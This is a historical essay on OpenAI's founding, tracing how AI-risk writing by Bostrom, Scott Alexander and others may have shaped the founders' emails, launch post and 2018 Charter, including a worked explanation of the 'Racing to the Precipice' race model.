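Altman had already written publicly about his fears in a blog post of 25 February 2015, where he called superhuman machine intelligence "probably the greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity". He argued that a machine might wipe us out without hating us, just as we wash our hands without wishing bacteria any harm, because most goals could make use of resources that people now use. This is Bostrom's instrumental convergence thesis in plainer words, and Altman praised *Superintelligence* in the same post. He thought progress might look slow and then suddenly "go vertical", but that it could also be gradual.

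Altman's second post, *Machine intelligence, part 2*, followed within days, in the first week of March according to Dataconomy's *Y Combinator's Sam Altman Jumps on AI Regulation Bandwagon* (2015). Altman wanted every government to regulate the development of superhuman AI. Companies would periodically show regulators what their systems could do. Beyond a certain point, developers might have to work on computers with no network connection, get human approval for each round of self-improvement, and let outsiders review parts of the code. He also wanted plenty of funding for groups that complied, especially those doing safety research. The first superhuman system would have a rule against harming humanity, which Altman credited to the science fiction writer Isaac Asimov.

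Altman thanked seven people for reading drafts, "especially Dario" Amodei. The others included Holden Karnofsky and Luke Muehlhauser, who then ran Yudkowsky's institute. Altman was not at the Puerto Rico conference two months earlier, but he evidently had sources besides Bostrom's book. He passes the tests of access and credit about as clearly as Legg does. He ran Y Combinator, which invests in young start-ups, and had no obvious commercial reason to ask for a new regulator. He did not suggest in the posts that he should build machine intelligence himself.

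### From regulation to a rival lab

Within three months Altman had a different remedy. On 25 May 2015 he wrote to Musk that he had been thinking about whether humanity could be stopped from developing AI, and had concluded "almost definitely not". If it was going to happen anyway, he wrote, it would be "good for someone other than Google to do it first". He asked whether Y Combinator should start "a Manhattan Project for AI", in which a nonprofit would hold the technology for the world and staff would be paid like those at a successful start-up. Musk replied two hours later that it was probably worth a conversation.

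In the email, Altman gave no reason for preferring someone other than Google, and did not claim that his own group would be more careful. Musk had paid for safety research that January, so Altman knew what kind of argument would appeal to him. Judging by the email alone, Altman could have been afraid, or he could have been ambitious and known how to appeal to Musk. The blog posts make it more likely that he was afraid, though he may also have been ambitious.

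On 24 June Altman sent a fuller plan. A team of seven to ten people would try to create the first general AI and use it for "individual empowerment", which he called the version of the future that seemed safest. A foundation would own the technology and use it for the good of the world. Five people would decide what that meant in unclear cases: Musk, Bill Gates, the eBay founder Pierre Omidyar, Dustin Moskovitz and Altman. Whoever ran the team would probably not be one of the five. The researchers' financial rewards would come from Y Combinator shares and so would not depend on what they built. Altman thought this would remove some of the conflict of interest. Musk agreed to all of it.

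Nobody on that list was a scholar, a public official or a specialist in AI safety. Bostrom had written that superintelligence should serve all of humanity, but Altman planned to have five technology entrepreneurs decide what humanity needed. Separating pay from results was a cleverer idea, though Y Combinator shares were also simply what Altman had to offer. Regulation remained part of his plan too. He and Musk had been working on a public letter about it, which he now proposed to release once the lab was under way.

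In an October email, Altman proposed adding a "Safety Board" to the plan, starting with himself and Musk, as a "second key" for releasing anything dangerous, according to *All the evidence unveiled so far in Musk v. Altman* by Hayden Field, a reporter at The Verge. Musk, who had hosted a meeting at SpaceX that August on DeepMind's oversight, replied that governance was critical and that he did not want to fund something that went the wrong way.

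On 20 November Altman put the idea in legal terms. The lab would be a Delaware nonprofit with Altman, Musk and Sutskever as directors, who would later elect two outsiders to the board. Its bylaws would require the board's consent before anyone released technology that might compromise "the safety of humanity", and the researchers' employment contracts would refer to the rule. In March Altman had wanted regulators to check on companies, but under this plan the founders and the two outsiders they chose would do the checking.

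It is unclear whether the rule ever took effect. Musk's reply discussed ownership and pay but not the safety clause, and none of the later emails in the archive mentions it. The board did not follow Altman's plan exactly, since ABC News' *Documents show OpenAI's long journey from nonprofit to $157B valued company* counts four founding directors. Because Altman wrote the clause in a private email, it is good evidence of what he intended in November 2015, but it doesn't show that any researcher worked under such a rule.

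In his reply, Musk also expressed his first recorded doubt about the nonprofit. He thought an ordinary company with a parallel nonprofit would probably be better, because combining a salary from the nonprofit with Y Combinator stock muddied people's incentives. But in another email that November, which Field quotes, he suggested an "independent, pure play 501c3", meaning purely a tax-exempt charity, devoted to spreading the benefits of strong AI widely.

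### A mission that recruits

The founders were frank with each other about the purpose of their public statements. On 22 November Greg Brockman, who was hiring the first team, sent Musk a draft of the launch announcement. Brockman wanted it to appeal to the research community, "or at least the subset we want to hire". He thought the best way to become a leading research institution was to enter the field as a neutral group that talked about humanity winning rather than any company winning. Musk asked for a bigger number than $100 million, "to avoid sounding hopeless relative to what Google or Facebook are spending". He suggested announcing $1 billion and promised to cover whatever others did not give.

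On 8 December Musk drafted the opening lines of the release. He wrote that OpenAI would advance digital intelligence in the way "most likely to benefit humanity as a whole", free of any obligation to make money. He told Altman that "the whole point of this release is to attract top talent". ABC News reports that OpenAI used almost the same sentence to state its goal when it applied for tax exemption, and OpenAI (2017) used it again in a filing with the state of California.

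The line could still be sincere, since a mission attracts people only if they care about it. In his draft, Musk admitted that the pay was low and hoped the goal mattered more. The salaries give some idea of how much it mattered. The first offers were for $175,000 a year and a small stake in Y Combinator's start-ups. On 11 December, the day of the launch, Altman heard that DeepMind was about to make everyone "massive counteroffers", and the next day OpenAI raised each salary by $100,000. According to figures that Brockman sent Musk in February 2016, the researcher Wojciech Zaremba had a verbal offer of about $1.25 million a year from Facebook, while DeepMind had offered John Schulman only $250,000. So Zaremba apparently gave up much higher pay to join, while Schulman gave up none, at least compared with DeepMind's offer.

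On launch day, Altman told Musk that the recruits felt great. He quoted them as saying "bring on the deepmind offers", since DeepMind unfortunately did not have "do the right thing" on its side. That afternoon, Musk wrote to the whole team that bigger organisations had them outmanned and outgunned, but that the team had right on its side. He called recruitment their most important consideration.

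Brockman and Musk worded the announcement to please a particular set of researchers, so its wording may reflect what those researchers had been reading more than what the founders had. That makes the public language weaker evidence of influence. But the appeal would have been useless if none of the researchers they wanted to hire had cared whether AI benefited humanity, which is slight evidence that the ideas behind the language did have influence. Some of that concern probably came from the debates about AI risk, though the emails do not show how the recruits acquired it.

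### "Should AI Be Open?"

In one case, a founder read a published argument and answered it. On 17 December, six days after OpenAI's launch, Scott Alexander, a psychiatrist writing under a pen name, published *Should AI Be Open?* (2015) on his blog, Slate Star Codex. It responded to an interview in which Altman promised that "anything the group develops will be available to everyone". When the interviewer asked whether this would help a "Dr. Evil", Altman answered that many AIs, held by many people, would stop the occasional bad actor.

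Alexander thought they were worrying about the wrong kind of AI developer. He imagined a race between Dr. Good, who will test his AI for as long as it takes to be sure it is safe, and Dr. Amoral, who just wants to finish first. Testing takes time, so Dr. Amoral would win if they were otherwise equal. The hope had been that the best researchers would all join Dr. Good and give him an advantage. But if Dr. Good publishes his discoveries before he has finished testing, Dr. Amoral can download them and switch on the AI right away, so the least careful developer sets the pace for everyone.

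How bad this is depends on whether there will be a "hard takeoff", a sudden jump from a system about as clever as a cow to one far cleverer than any person, and on whether such a system would be hard to control. Alexander conceded that if progress is slow and control is easy, many people will have AIs of similar strength and OpenAI's approach makes sense, because openness stops any one company from hoarding power. If progress is sudden, there is hardly any time in which everybody can have their own AI. And if control is hard, a cow-level system that behaves well may have a successor that doesn't. Alexander did not know how sudden progress would be or how hard control would be, but he thought a monopoly was far less bad than extinction, and that governments had some practice in dealing with monopolies. He guessed that competition had made OpenAI desperate, and hoped its leaders would "have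 a process for deciding which results not to share too quickly".

Alexander openly borrowed the essay's argument, calling his picture of the race "Bostromian" and referring readers to *Superintelligence* for the full case. The Future of Life Institute ran the essay as a guest post while it was distributing Musk's research money, so his gift had not stopped the institute from publishing criticism of his new lab.

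Alexander's essay reached OpenAI on 2 January 2016, when a rival, Demis Hassabis, sent it to Musk. Internal Tech Emails' *Steve Jobs and hiring* (2026) reprints the exchange from a trial document that names Hassabis as the sender. Hassabis told Musk that he had seen him, Altman and others praising open source in interviews, and presumed they knew it was not "some sort of panacea that will somehow magically solve the safety problem". He said there were many good arguments that the approach was very dangerous and might increase the risk to the world, and linked to the essay for some of the more obvious ones. He asked to hear Musk's counter-arguments.

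Musk forwarded the email to Altman, Sutskever and Brockman six minutes later, without comment. Sutskever replied within the hour. He gave a fair summary of the argument, which was that if there is a hard takeoff, and safe AI is harder to build than unsafe AI, then releasing everything makes it easy for an unscrupulous person with an overwhelming amount of hardware to build the unsafe kind. He offered no counter-argument. As AI got nearer, he wrote, "it will make sense to start being less open". He said the "Open" in the company's name meant that everyone should benefit from AI once it was built, and that it was "totally OK to not share the science". He added in brackets that sharing everything was still the right strategy in the short term, and possibly the medium term, "for recruitment purposes". Musk replied "Yup" five minutes later.

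This is about as good as evidence of access gets, because Sutskever had read a particular essay, or at least knew it well enough to state both of its conditions, and he accepted its conclusion in front of his co-founders. But the essay probably did not give them the idea of keeping secrets. Altman already expected in June an "ongoing conversation" about which work to release, and the second key and the bylaws would have been pointless in a lab that published everything. Alexander had criticised OpenAI's public position, but its private position had been closer to his own for at least six months.

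The public language did change soon afterwards. In March 2016 a fact-checker from *Wired* asked whether OpenAI was giving away all its research. Brockman proposed answering that this was the best approach in the short term, but that later "it might be better not to immediately share a potentially dangerous technology". This differed greatly from Altman's promise in December. Alexander's essay may have pushed the founders to admit what they had already planned. The timing fits, but Brockman did not mention Alexander. Open Philanthropy linked to the same essay a year later when it described its disagreement with OpenAI over openness.

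OpenAI also had a commercial reason for secrecy. In January 2018 Andrej Karpathy, who had left OpenAI for Tesla, warned Musk that a lab which published its work but could not seriously compete with Google might only be helping Google "for free". His concern was rivals with more computers, and it did not depend on Bostrom's arguments. Sutskever's email had given the safety argument for secrecy when OpenAI was three weeks old and had almost nothing worth hiding, so it is hard to dismiss safety as a later excuse. By 2018 OpenAI had both reasons, and the emails don't show how much each contributed to its secrecy.

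Whether this counts as academic influence depends on how indirect the influence can be. An Oxford philosopher's book shaped a blogger's essay, which Demis Hassabis, the head of DeepMind, sent to Musk, who passed it to Sutskever, who answered it. Each step is documented, but no academic took part in the exchange, and Hassabis had interests of his own. Three weeks earlier, his company had been trying to hire OpenAI's staff. He stood to gain from talking Musk out of openness, because it helped OpenAI recruit, but also to lose, because DeepMind could use whatever OpenAI published. Sutskever boasted in 2017 that DeepMind had done so with one of OpenAI's algorithms.

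### DeepMind and the fear of a dictator

Hassabis was also the person the founders feared most. Musk's first suggestion for the lab's name was "Freemind", meant as the opposite of DeepMind's "one-ring-to-rule-them-all approach". In February 2016 he told Brockman to pay whatever it took to hire the best people, because otherwise "we will get whipped by Deepmind". He added that DeepMind was causing him "extreme mental stress" and that it would be very bad news if its "one mind to rule the world philosophy" won.

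Musk's rivalry with DeepMind and his fear of AI are hard to treat as competing explanations, because he wanted to beat DeepMind largely out of fear of what it would do if it won. That fear makes sense only if the first company to build AGI could dominate all the others, which is close to the disputed claim about speed in *Superintelligence*. Musk could have taken the idea from Bostrom, whom he had heard speak in Puerto Rico, but the only hint of a source in the emails is an allusion to Tolkien.

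The founders turned against the nonprofit because of the same rivalry. In December 2016 Musk wrote to colleagues at his company Neuralink that DeepMind was moving very fast and that making OpenAI a nonprofit "might, in hindsight, have been the wrong move", since people there felt less urgency. In the summer of 2017 Sutskever explained that progress now depended on running very large experiments. He said OpenAI needed to go from 600 graphics processors to 5,000 as soon as possible, and that its spending on hardware would have to rise exponentially. The next day, according to Brockman's notes, Musk said that a nonprofit had been right early on but might not be right any more. Brockman and Sutskever agreed. A week later Musk forwarded a news article about China's plans for AI as another possible reason to change course. The founders needed money to keep up, and nobody in these messages argued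 that a for-profit company would be safer.

In August 2017, Shivon Zilis, the go-between in negotiations over a new company, reported that Brockman and Sutskever had one non-negotiable demand, an "ironclad agreement" that no single person would have absolute control of AGI. In September, Musk wanted the right to appoint four directors and wrote that he would "unequivocally have initial control", though he expected this to change quickly as the board grew to twelve or more. A draft table of shares gave him 51.2% and Altman, Brockman and Sutskever 11% each.

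On 20 September Sutskever sent Musk and Altman an email titled "Honest Thoughts", which Brockman also signed. He told Musk that the proposed structure gave him a path to "unilateral absolute control over the AGI". Sutskever wrote that Musk had said he did not want such control, but had shown in the negotiation that it mattered to him a great deal. He described OpenAI's goal as "to make the future good and to avoid an AGI dictatorship". He and Brockman shared Musk's fear that Hassabis might create one, so they thought it was a bad idea to build a company in which Musk could become a dictator if he chose to.

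They questioned Altman too, saying they did not understand why he cared so much about being chief executive and asking whether AGI was truly his main motivation and how it connected to his political goals. They also admitted that the prospect of making money in two or three years had driven their own decisions, which was why they had not objected to Musk's terms earlier. They compared this attitude to that of AI experts who dismiss safety because they do not really believe they will build AGI.

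The letter seems sincere, because Sutskever and Brockman were risking their main donor by sending it, and they lost him. Musk replied nine minutes later that he had had enough and would stop funding OpenAI until they committed to staying. The letter shows that at least two founders took the prospect of AGI seriously enough to turn down a very rich partner over who would control it. They also acknowledged in it that money had nearly decided the matter.

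In autumn 2017 the founders worried mainly about which person would control AGI. It is less clear that scholarship had anything to do with this worry. The fear of tyrants is much older than the literature on AI, and Bostrom and Alexander worried more that nobody could control AGI. Alexander had complained in 2015 that OpenAI's founders talked about who would "use" a superhuman intelligence "as if it were a microwave", and two years later his complaint still partly applied.

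Brockman's notes from a call that September are evidence to the contrary. OpenAI's *The truth Elon left out* (2026) prints part of them. On the call, Sutskever suggested that the new company's mission might be "to minimize ex risk by building friendly AGI". "Ex risk" is short for existential risk, and "friendly" is Yudkowsky's word. Neither term appears in the launch announcement that Musk and Altman had drafted. Sutskever used the researchers' vocabulary in private, among people he did not need to recruit, which is better evidence that he had absorbed their way of thinking than any public use would be.

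The same notes show where the legal design came from. Sutskever wanted a company "beholden to the mission", and Musk liked the idea of a "B-corp", their shorthand for a public benefit corporation. He said he had "never even heard of a B-corp until sam brought it up". Musk had one registered in Delaware on 15 September, but the talks collapsed five days later and OpenAI remained a nonprofit for the time being. Law professors' arguments about corporate purpose influenced this negotiation through a legal form that Delaware had made available, and apparently through Altman's general knowledge of business.

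Open Philanthropy had a more direct interest in the structure. On 22 September Zilis told Musk that, according to Altman, Karnofsky "was irked by the move to for-profit" and might give substantially more if OpenAI stayed a nonprofit, though he had made no firm commitment. Altman mentioned $100 million. The account was third-hand by the time it reached Musk, and the talks had already failed. But it shows Karnofsky using the prospect of money to influence OpenAI's design, which records of his access to the board could not show.

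Brockman wrote the most careful private statement of OpenAI's principles on 31 January 2018, in reply to a message from Musk predicting "certain failure relative to Google". "Our biggest tool is the moral high ground", Brockman wrote. To keep it, he said, OpenAI should try its best to stay a nonprofit, put more effort into safety and the control problem, give governments unbiased advice and set an example for the research community. He added that "it doesn't matter who wins if everyone dies", and that OpenAI should not be willing to destroy the world in a race to the finish. Two months later, Altman sent Musk a draft of OpenAI's Charter that included a related promise.

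Brockman's word "tool" can be read cynically, to mean that safety is a way to win. He may instead have described his principles as an advantage so that Musk, who cared about winning, would let him keep them. Bostrom and Alexander had already argued that a careless race could kill everyone, including the winner, but Brockman credited nobody for the argument. By 2018 it was common enough around OpenAI that he might not have thought of it as anyone's in particular.

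### The trial, and what the litigants left out

*Musk v. Altman* went to trial in California in late April 2026. Musk testified first, and Axios' *Musk casts himself as AI's good guy in testimony vs. OpenAI* (2026) reports that he presented himself as a leading advocate of AI safety. OpenAI countered that he had been content with a for-profit company as long as he thought he could control it. Both sides had a lot to gain from their version of 2015. According to Bloomberg Government's *Altman Testifies About 'Hair-Raising' OpenAI Chat With Musk*, Musk wanted tens of billions of dollars, the reversal of OpenAI's conversion to a for-profit company, and the removal of Altman and Brockman. OpenAI argued that he was mainly trying to damage a competitor of his company xAI.

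Stuart Russell, who had helped organise the Puerto Rico conference, testified as an expert, but the judge, Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers, limited what he could tell the jury. He had not written any of the emails, so even without those limits he could have told the jury more about the dangers of AI than about why Altman and Musk started a lab. Musk lost because he had sued too late, and the verdict did not settle what the founding mission had been or whether OpenAI had abandoned it.

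The trial did produce new documents, which show how misleading the earlier, partial releases could be. When OpenAI published the exchange about openness in March 2024, it hid Hassabis's name, as the copy saved by the GitHub user sdan (2024) shows. Readers could not know that the acquaintance worrying about safety ran the rival lab. OpenAI published the exchange to show that Musk had approved of withholding research. Fortune (2024) reported that the emails showed him signing off on the idea, but his reply, "Yup", is thin evidence for that.

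The choice of extracts matters as much as the redactions. In December 2024 OpenAI (2024) published a timeline that began with Musk questioning the nonprofit in November 2015 and quoted his preference for an ordinary company. It left out that he also suggested a pure charity that month. Musk's lawyers were selective in the opposite direction. They quoted him as wanting OpenAI to remain "essentially" a philanthropic endeavour, but in Brockman's notes he asks how to move from a nonprofit to something philanthropic that was also a "B-corp or C-corp or something". They also quoted Brockman's private remark that it would be wrong to "steal the non-profit" from Musk. OpenAI published more of that entry but left out part of the middle.

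Copies of the emails also differ in small ways that can mislead readers. In the court's version of the "Honest Thoughts" thread, Altman replied the next morning that he remained enthusiastic about the nonprofit. OpenAI's version gives his reply the same timestamp as Musk's angry one, which makes Altman look quicker to defend the nonprofit than he was.

One of OpenAI's redactions hid a remark about an AI policy organisation. In his January 2018 letter, Brockman listed candidates for the board. OpenAI blacked out all of them, but the court copy includes his note on one, who ran the Partnership on AI, a body that large technology companies had set up to discuss the responsible use of AI. Brockman thought that Hassabis had created it "to steal OpenAI's thunder", but that the candidate would bring "a lot of outside credibility". He did not mention anything the Partnership had published.

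No founder names Bostrom, Yudkowsky or any other writer on AI risk in the archived emails, and nobody mentions bias or discrimination. The absence of bias and discrimination fits what else is known about the founders' interests. The absence of writers on AI risk is weaker evidence against their influence than it seems, because lawyers chose these documents for a case about money, promises and control, and would have had little use for an email recommending a book. Amodei's comments on Altman's drafts would be more useful here than most of the exhibits, but the lawsuit didn't concern them.

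The founders often settled things by phone or in person, so a good deal was never in writing. Musk first replied to Altman by suggesting they talk. In December 2018, Altman offered to update Musk on fundraising and hardware, but wrote that he "would prefer not to put either of those in email".

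## OpenAI's public commitments compared with earlier academic proposals

In the surviving emails, none of OpenAI's founders named a writer on AI risk as a source, but readers can compare the wording of the company's public promises with earlier academic writing. OpenAI filed a certificate of incorporation in Delaware on 8 December 2015 and announced itself in a blog post three days later. In 2018 it published a Charter, a short list of principles that OpenAI described as the strategy it had refined over the previous two years.

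Most of the academic texts that resemble these documents came from Bostrom and his colleagues at Oxford. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) modelled a race between teams building AI. Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014) included a section on collaboration, which *Superintelligence 28*, a reading-group guide from March 2015, summarises. In *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* (2016), Bostrom asked how much AI developers should publish. Another possible source is the list of 23 principles from the Asilomar conference in January 2017, which several thousand AI researchers signed, according to *Activism by the AI Community*.

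| Idea | Earliest close academic statement | OpenAI's wording | Match | Credit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI should benefit everyone | Bostrom's common good principle, 2014 | "benefit humanity as a whole" (2015); "benefits all of humanity" (2018) | Close, but many people used such words | None |
| AI should be in many hands | None that Bostrom knew of before OpenAI's launch | "as broadly and evenly distributed as is possible safely" (2015) | OpenAI came first | Bostrom quoted Musk |
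| A race could crowd out safety | Armstrong and colleagues, 2013 | "a competitive race without time for adequate safety precautions" (2018) | Close | None |
| A trailing team should help the leader | Armstrong and colleagues' advice to merge teams, 2013 | "stop competing with and start assisting this project" (2018) | Same aim, different method | None |
| Publish less later, but share safety work | Bostrom, 2016–17 | Safety and security concerns "will reduce our traditional publishing" (2018) | Close | None |
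| Developers should cooperate | Asilomar principles, 2017 | "actively cooperate with other research and policy institutions" (2018) | Loose | None |
| Very large profits should go to everyone | Bostrom's profit ceiling, 2014 | Capped profit (2019) | Same aim, different method | None known |

OpenAI did not credit an academic source for any of the commitments in the table. In the Charter, it mentioned feedback from "many people internal and external to OpenAI" but did not name them. Its founders' access to the academic work is much easier to establish, since Altman had read *Superintelligence* and Musk and Sutskever had met Bostrom's circle in Puerto Rico. The case for influence therefore depends on the dates, the details of each match, and whether something else explains the wording equally well.

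### The certificate and the launch post

The certificate is the plainest of the three documents. OpenAI attached it to the *Initial Registration Form* (2017) it filed to register as a charity in California. The company's specific purpose was to fund the research, development and distribution of AI technology. The technology would benefit the public, and the company would "seek to open source technology for the public benefit when applicable". Much of the rest is what American tax law requires of a charity, such as a ban on supporting political candidates and a rule about who gets the assets if the company closes. The certificate contains nothing about safety, superintelligence or races to develop AI, and shows no influence from Bostrom and his colleagues.

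Altman planned to require the board's consent before anyone released dangerous technology. The table of contents for the bylaws on the same form lists sections on meetings, committees, officers, grants and conflicts of interest, but none on safety or the release of technology. OpenAI could have put such a rule under a more general heading, but the lack of a dedicated section makes it less likely that the lawyers kept it.

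The launch post has more in common with the literature on AI risk. Conn (2015), in *OpenAI Announced*, reproduced it for the Future of Life Institute on the day it appeared. In it, Brockman and Sutskever wrote that it was hard to imagine how much human-level AI could damage society "if built or used incorrectly". That phrase covers the two problems at the centre of Bostrom's work, which he called the control problem (how to design AI that does what its makers intend) and the political problem (how to get the people who control it to use it for the common good). Still, the overlap may not reflect Bostrom's influence, since anyone who thinks about a dangerous machine will probably notice that it could malfunction or be misused.

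The post originally promised to distribute AI broadly only as far as was safe. On 8 December, Musk and Altman exchanged drafts of the opening, and both wrote of spreading AI technology "as broadly as possible" (*OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)*). In the version that Conn copied three days later, AI should be as broadly and evenly distributed "as is possible safely". Somebody at OpenAI had therefore qualified the promise before the launch, six days before Scott Alexander published his criticism of it. The copy now on the company's website, OpenAI (2015), has "as possible" without "safely". It is unclear when or why the word was removed, but a historian who used only the current copy would think the founders had been more careless about openness than they were.

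The founders cited no research on AI risk in the post, but journalists soon connected OpenAI to it. Three days after the launch, Lashinsky (2015), in *Why Elon Musk and Reid Hoffman are Funding Smart Machines*, discussed OpenAI alongside the film *Ex Machina* and a talk Bostrom had given that March about the difficulty of containing a superintelligent AI.

### A model of the race

Armstrong and colleagues assumed in their model that the first powerful AI would transform the world. Each team would therefore want to finish first and might skimp on precautions to do so.

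1. There are n teams. Each has a capability c, a random number between 0 and μ, with every value equally likely.
2. Each team chooses a level of safety s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety).
3. Each team's score is c − s, because precautions slow it down. The team with the highest score builds the first AI.
4. The winner's AI works with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s. The losers' precautions make no difference.

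The number μ measures how much skill matters. A team can gain at most one point by abandoning all its precautions, so when μ is large, the most capable team usually wins anyway and teams gain little by taking risks.

The payoffs depend on e, which the model's authors call enmity. It measures how much each team minds another team's victory.

| Outcome | Payoff to a team |
|---|---|
| It wins and its AI works | 1 |
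| Another team wins and that team's AI works | 1 − e |
| The winner's AI causes a disaster | 0 |

If e is 0, a team does not care who succeeds, and if e is 1, it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

"Racing to the Precipice" looks for the Nash equilibrium, a set of choices from which no team can gain by changing only its own. In the simplest case, no team knows any team's capability, including its own. The paper considers this close to the real situation in 2013, when researchers knew what resources they had but not how hard AI would be to build. In this case, all n teams choose the same safety level, s, and each wins with probability 1/n.

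Suppose one team cuts its safety by a tiny amount ε. Its chance of winning rises by about ε/μ. Winning is worth s to it, and losing is worth s(1 − e), so the difference is se and the cut gains it ε × se/μ. But the team might have won anyway, with probability 1/n, and now its AI is slightly more likely to fail. That costs it ε/n. The team stops cutting when the gain equals the cost:

se/μ = 1/n, so s = μ/(en)

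If μ is at least as large as en, every team takes full precautions. Otherwise the probability of disaster is 1 − μ/(en).

For two teams with μ = 0.8 and e = 1, the formula gives s = 0.8/2 = 0.4, so the chance of disaster is 60%. Both teams would do much better if they took full precautions, since each would then win half the time and have an expected payoff of 0.5. But if one team cut its safety to 0.9 while the other stayed at 1, it would win about 62% of the time and its expected payoff would rise to about 0.56. The other team has the same incentive, so they keep undercutting each other until both reach 0.4. Each then has an expected payoff of only 0.2, and neither can improve it alone, because moving to either 0.3 or 0.5 would lower that team's payoff to about 0.19.

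If enmity is halved to 0.5, the teams choose a safety level of s = 0.8, and the chance of disaster falls to 20%. If enmity instead stays at 1 and a third team joins, safety drops to about 0.27 and the chance of disaster rises to 73%.

The authors also considered better-informed teams. A team that knows only its own capability x chooses s = x/(en − e + 1), up to a maximum of 1, so weaker teams take bigger risks. If everybody's capability is public, only the leader's advantage over the runner-up matters. Call this lead Δ. To overtake a leader with safety s, the runner-up would have to cut its own safety to s − Δ. It will not bother if that is worth no more than letting the leader win, which is worth s(1 − e). The leader can therefore afford a safety level of Δ/e, again up to 1, but no more. For the two teams in the example, the chances of disaster are:

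| What each team knows | e = 1 | e = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 60% | 20% |
| Its own capability | 73% | 64% |
| Everybody's capability | 73% | 49% |

"Racing to the Precipice" describes as surprising its finding that teams are safest when they know nothing about their own or each other's capabilities. A team has a reason to take risks if it knows it is behind, or to hurry if it is leading and knows a rival is close.

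A university institute published the model, but Carl Shulman co-wrote it while he was a research fellow at Yudkowsky's institute, according to MIRI's *New Paper*.

Miles Brundage, in comments printed in *Superintelligence 28*, thought the model was probably too simple to fit reality and was mainly useful for testing assumptions. He doubted that developers must trade capability for safety. Customers might prefer to buy from careful companies, and AI that works closely with people might have to be safe to be useful. If he was right, a company could invest in safety out of self-interest, without a special promise to stop racing.

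### The stop-and-assist clause

OpenAI promised in its Charter that if a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" came close to building AGI first, OpenAI would stop competing with it and start helping. It made this promise because it was worried about a race in the late stages of developing AGI, which it defined as highly autonomous systems that outperform people at most economically valuable work. OpenAI would work out the details case by case, but a typical trigger would be "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years".

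In the model, this clause would reduce n, the number of teams, by one, and would also reduce OpenAI's own enmity. OpenAI wrote that it would consider its mission fulfilled if its work helped others to build beneficial AGI, so it claimed to value a rival's success almost as much as its own. The clause would not affect μ, which depends mostly on the technology. But OpenAI might need more information, because it cannot know when to stop unless it knows how close its rival is. In the model, such information usually raises the risk. The danger is small if enmity is very low, because the leader's safety is its lead divided by enmity (Δ/e), so when e is close to zero even a slim lead is enough for full precautions.

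The clause could make a dangerous race considerably safer, but OpenAI's withdrawal would end the race only if OpenAI were the leader's only serious rival. Suppose three projects have capabilities of 0.7, 0.5 and 0.3, all three know this, and enmity is 1. The leader is 0.2 ahead, so it chooses a safety level of 0.2 and the chance of disaster is 80%. If OpenAI is the runner-up and withdraws, the leader's closest rival is 0.4 behind and the chance of disaster falls to 60%. If OpenAI's help then raises the leader's capability to 0.8, the chance falls to 50%. If there were no third project, OpenAI's withdrawal would leave the leader with nobody to race, and it could take full precautions.

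The clause also applied only to rivals that OpenAI considered value-aligned and safety-conscious. OpenAI would mind losing to these rivals least, so the promise reduced enmity mainly where it was already low. DeepMind, the rival most likely to be ahead, might not have qualified if Sutskever and Brockman still feared in 2018 that Hassabis might create an AGI dictatorship.

Antitrust law was another difficulty. Felstead (2025) argues in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* that fear of antitrust action may deter AI companies from cooperating on safety even when the public would benefit. An agreement by one company to stop competing with another seems especially likely to attract a regulator's attention.

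OpenAI's fear of a race very plausibly owed something to Bostrom and his co-authors. *Superintelligence* included a version of the race model, and by 2018 the idea that competition could lead developers to neglect precautions was common around OpenAI. The clause was more original. Armstrong and colleagues had recommended building trust, sharing discoveries, agreeing on common aims and merging teams into joint projects, but they had not suggested that a trailing team should promise to help the leader, or set a two-year trigger. The nearest earlier proposal is in the version of the openness paper published in *Global Policy* in May 2017. There Bostrom listed "formal or informal pledges of collaboration" among the ways to give rival developers a stake in each other's success, along with owning each other's shares, and added that a trusted neutral party could monitor each project's progress.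 OpenAI's promise was a pledge of this type, but it made no provision for a neutral party, so OpenAI would presumably decide for itself whether the trigger had been met.

Felstead compares the clause with a 2019 paper on cooperation by Amanda Askell, then at OpenAI, and colleagues. They described the race to the bottom on safety as a collective action problem, in which everyone would be better off cooperating but each believes it would gain by defecting. The paper appeared a year after the Charter, so it cannot have been a source for the clause, though it may well reflect how people at OpenAI had been thinking.

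In April 2026 OpenAI published new principles that omitted the Charter's promise to step aside (Euronews, 2026), although the Charter was still on its website that June. Also in April, Altman wrote on his blog that AGI has a "ring of power" to it that makes people do crazy things. He thought the only solution was to share the technology broadly so that nobody has the ring. This remedy is much closer to the 2015 launch post than to the race model, in which adding competitors usually makes a disaster more likely.

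### Benefits for all of humanity

OpenAI's best-known promise, to ensure that AGI benefits all of humanity, closely resembles the common good principle in Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence*. Under this principle, anyone who builds a superintelligence should do so to benefit "all of humanity", and should make it serve ethical ideals that many people hold in common. Bostrom thought developers should endorse something like this early, while nobody yet knew who would build superintelligence first and everyone had reason to want the winner to share the benefits.

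In December 2015, the founders announced that OpenAI would try to benefit "humanity as a whole", which was more or less what Bostrom had proposed. In the Charter they changed this to "all of humanity", Bostrom's phrase, and wrote that OpenAI's "primary fiduciary duty is to humanity". They left out his reference to ethical ideals. But OpenAI was a charity, so it had to benefit the public, and its certificate of incorporation already included a commitment to do so. A nonprofit that hoped to build such a powerful technology would probably have said it was for humanity even without Bostrom's work.

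OpenAI could have changed "humanity as a whole" to "all of humanity" without going back to Bostrom's book. Between the two statements, the participants at Asilomar had adopted a principle very much like his, that superintelligence should serve widely shared ethical ideals and benefit all humanity, not just one state or organisation. Another of their principles was that the prosperity AI creates should benefit all of humanity. Anyone drafting a charter for an AI company in 2018 could have taken the words from that list, or from one of the thousands of people who had signed it.

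Bostrom later offered a reason for such a principle in *Policy Desiderata in the Development of Machine Superintelligence*, written with Dafoe and Flynn. The paper addressed AI companies directly, as well as states and investors. *(notes on) Policy Desiderata for Superintelligent AI* summarises their argument that people who are forced to take a risk should, in fairness, get a share of any reward, and that a risk of extinction falls on everyone. OpenAI did not make this argument in the Charter. If it had, the case for influence would be much stronger, because an unusual reason is harder to reach independently than a popular conclusion.

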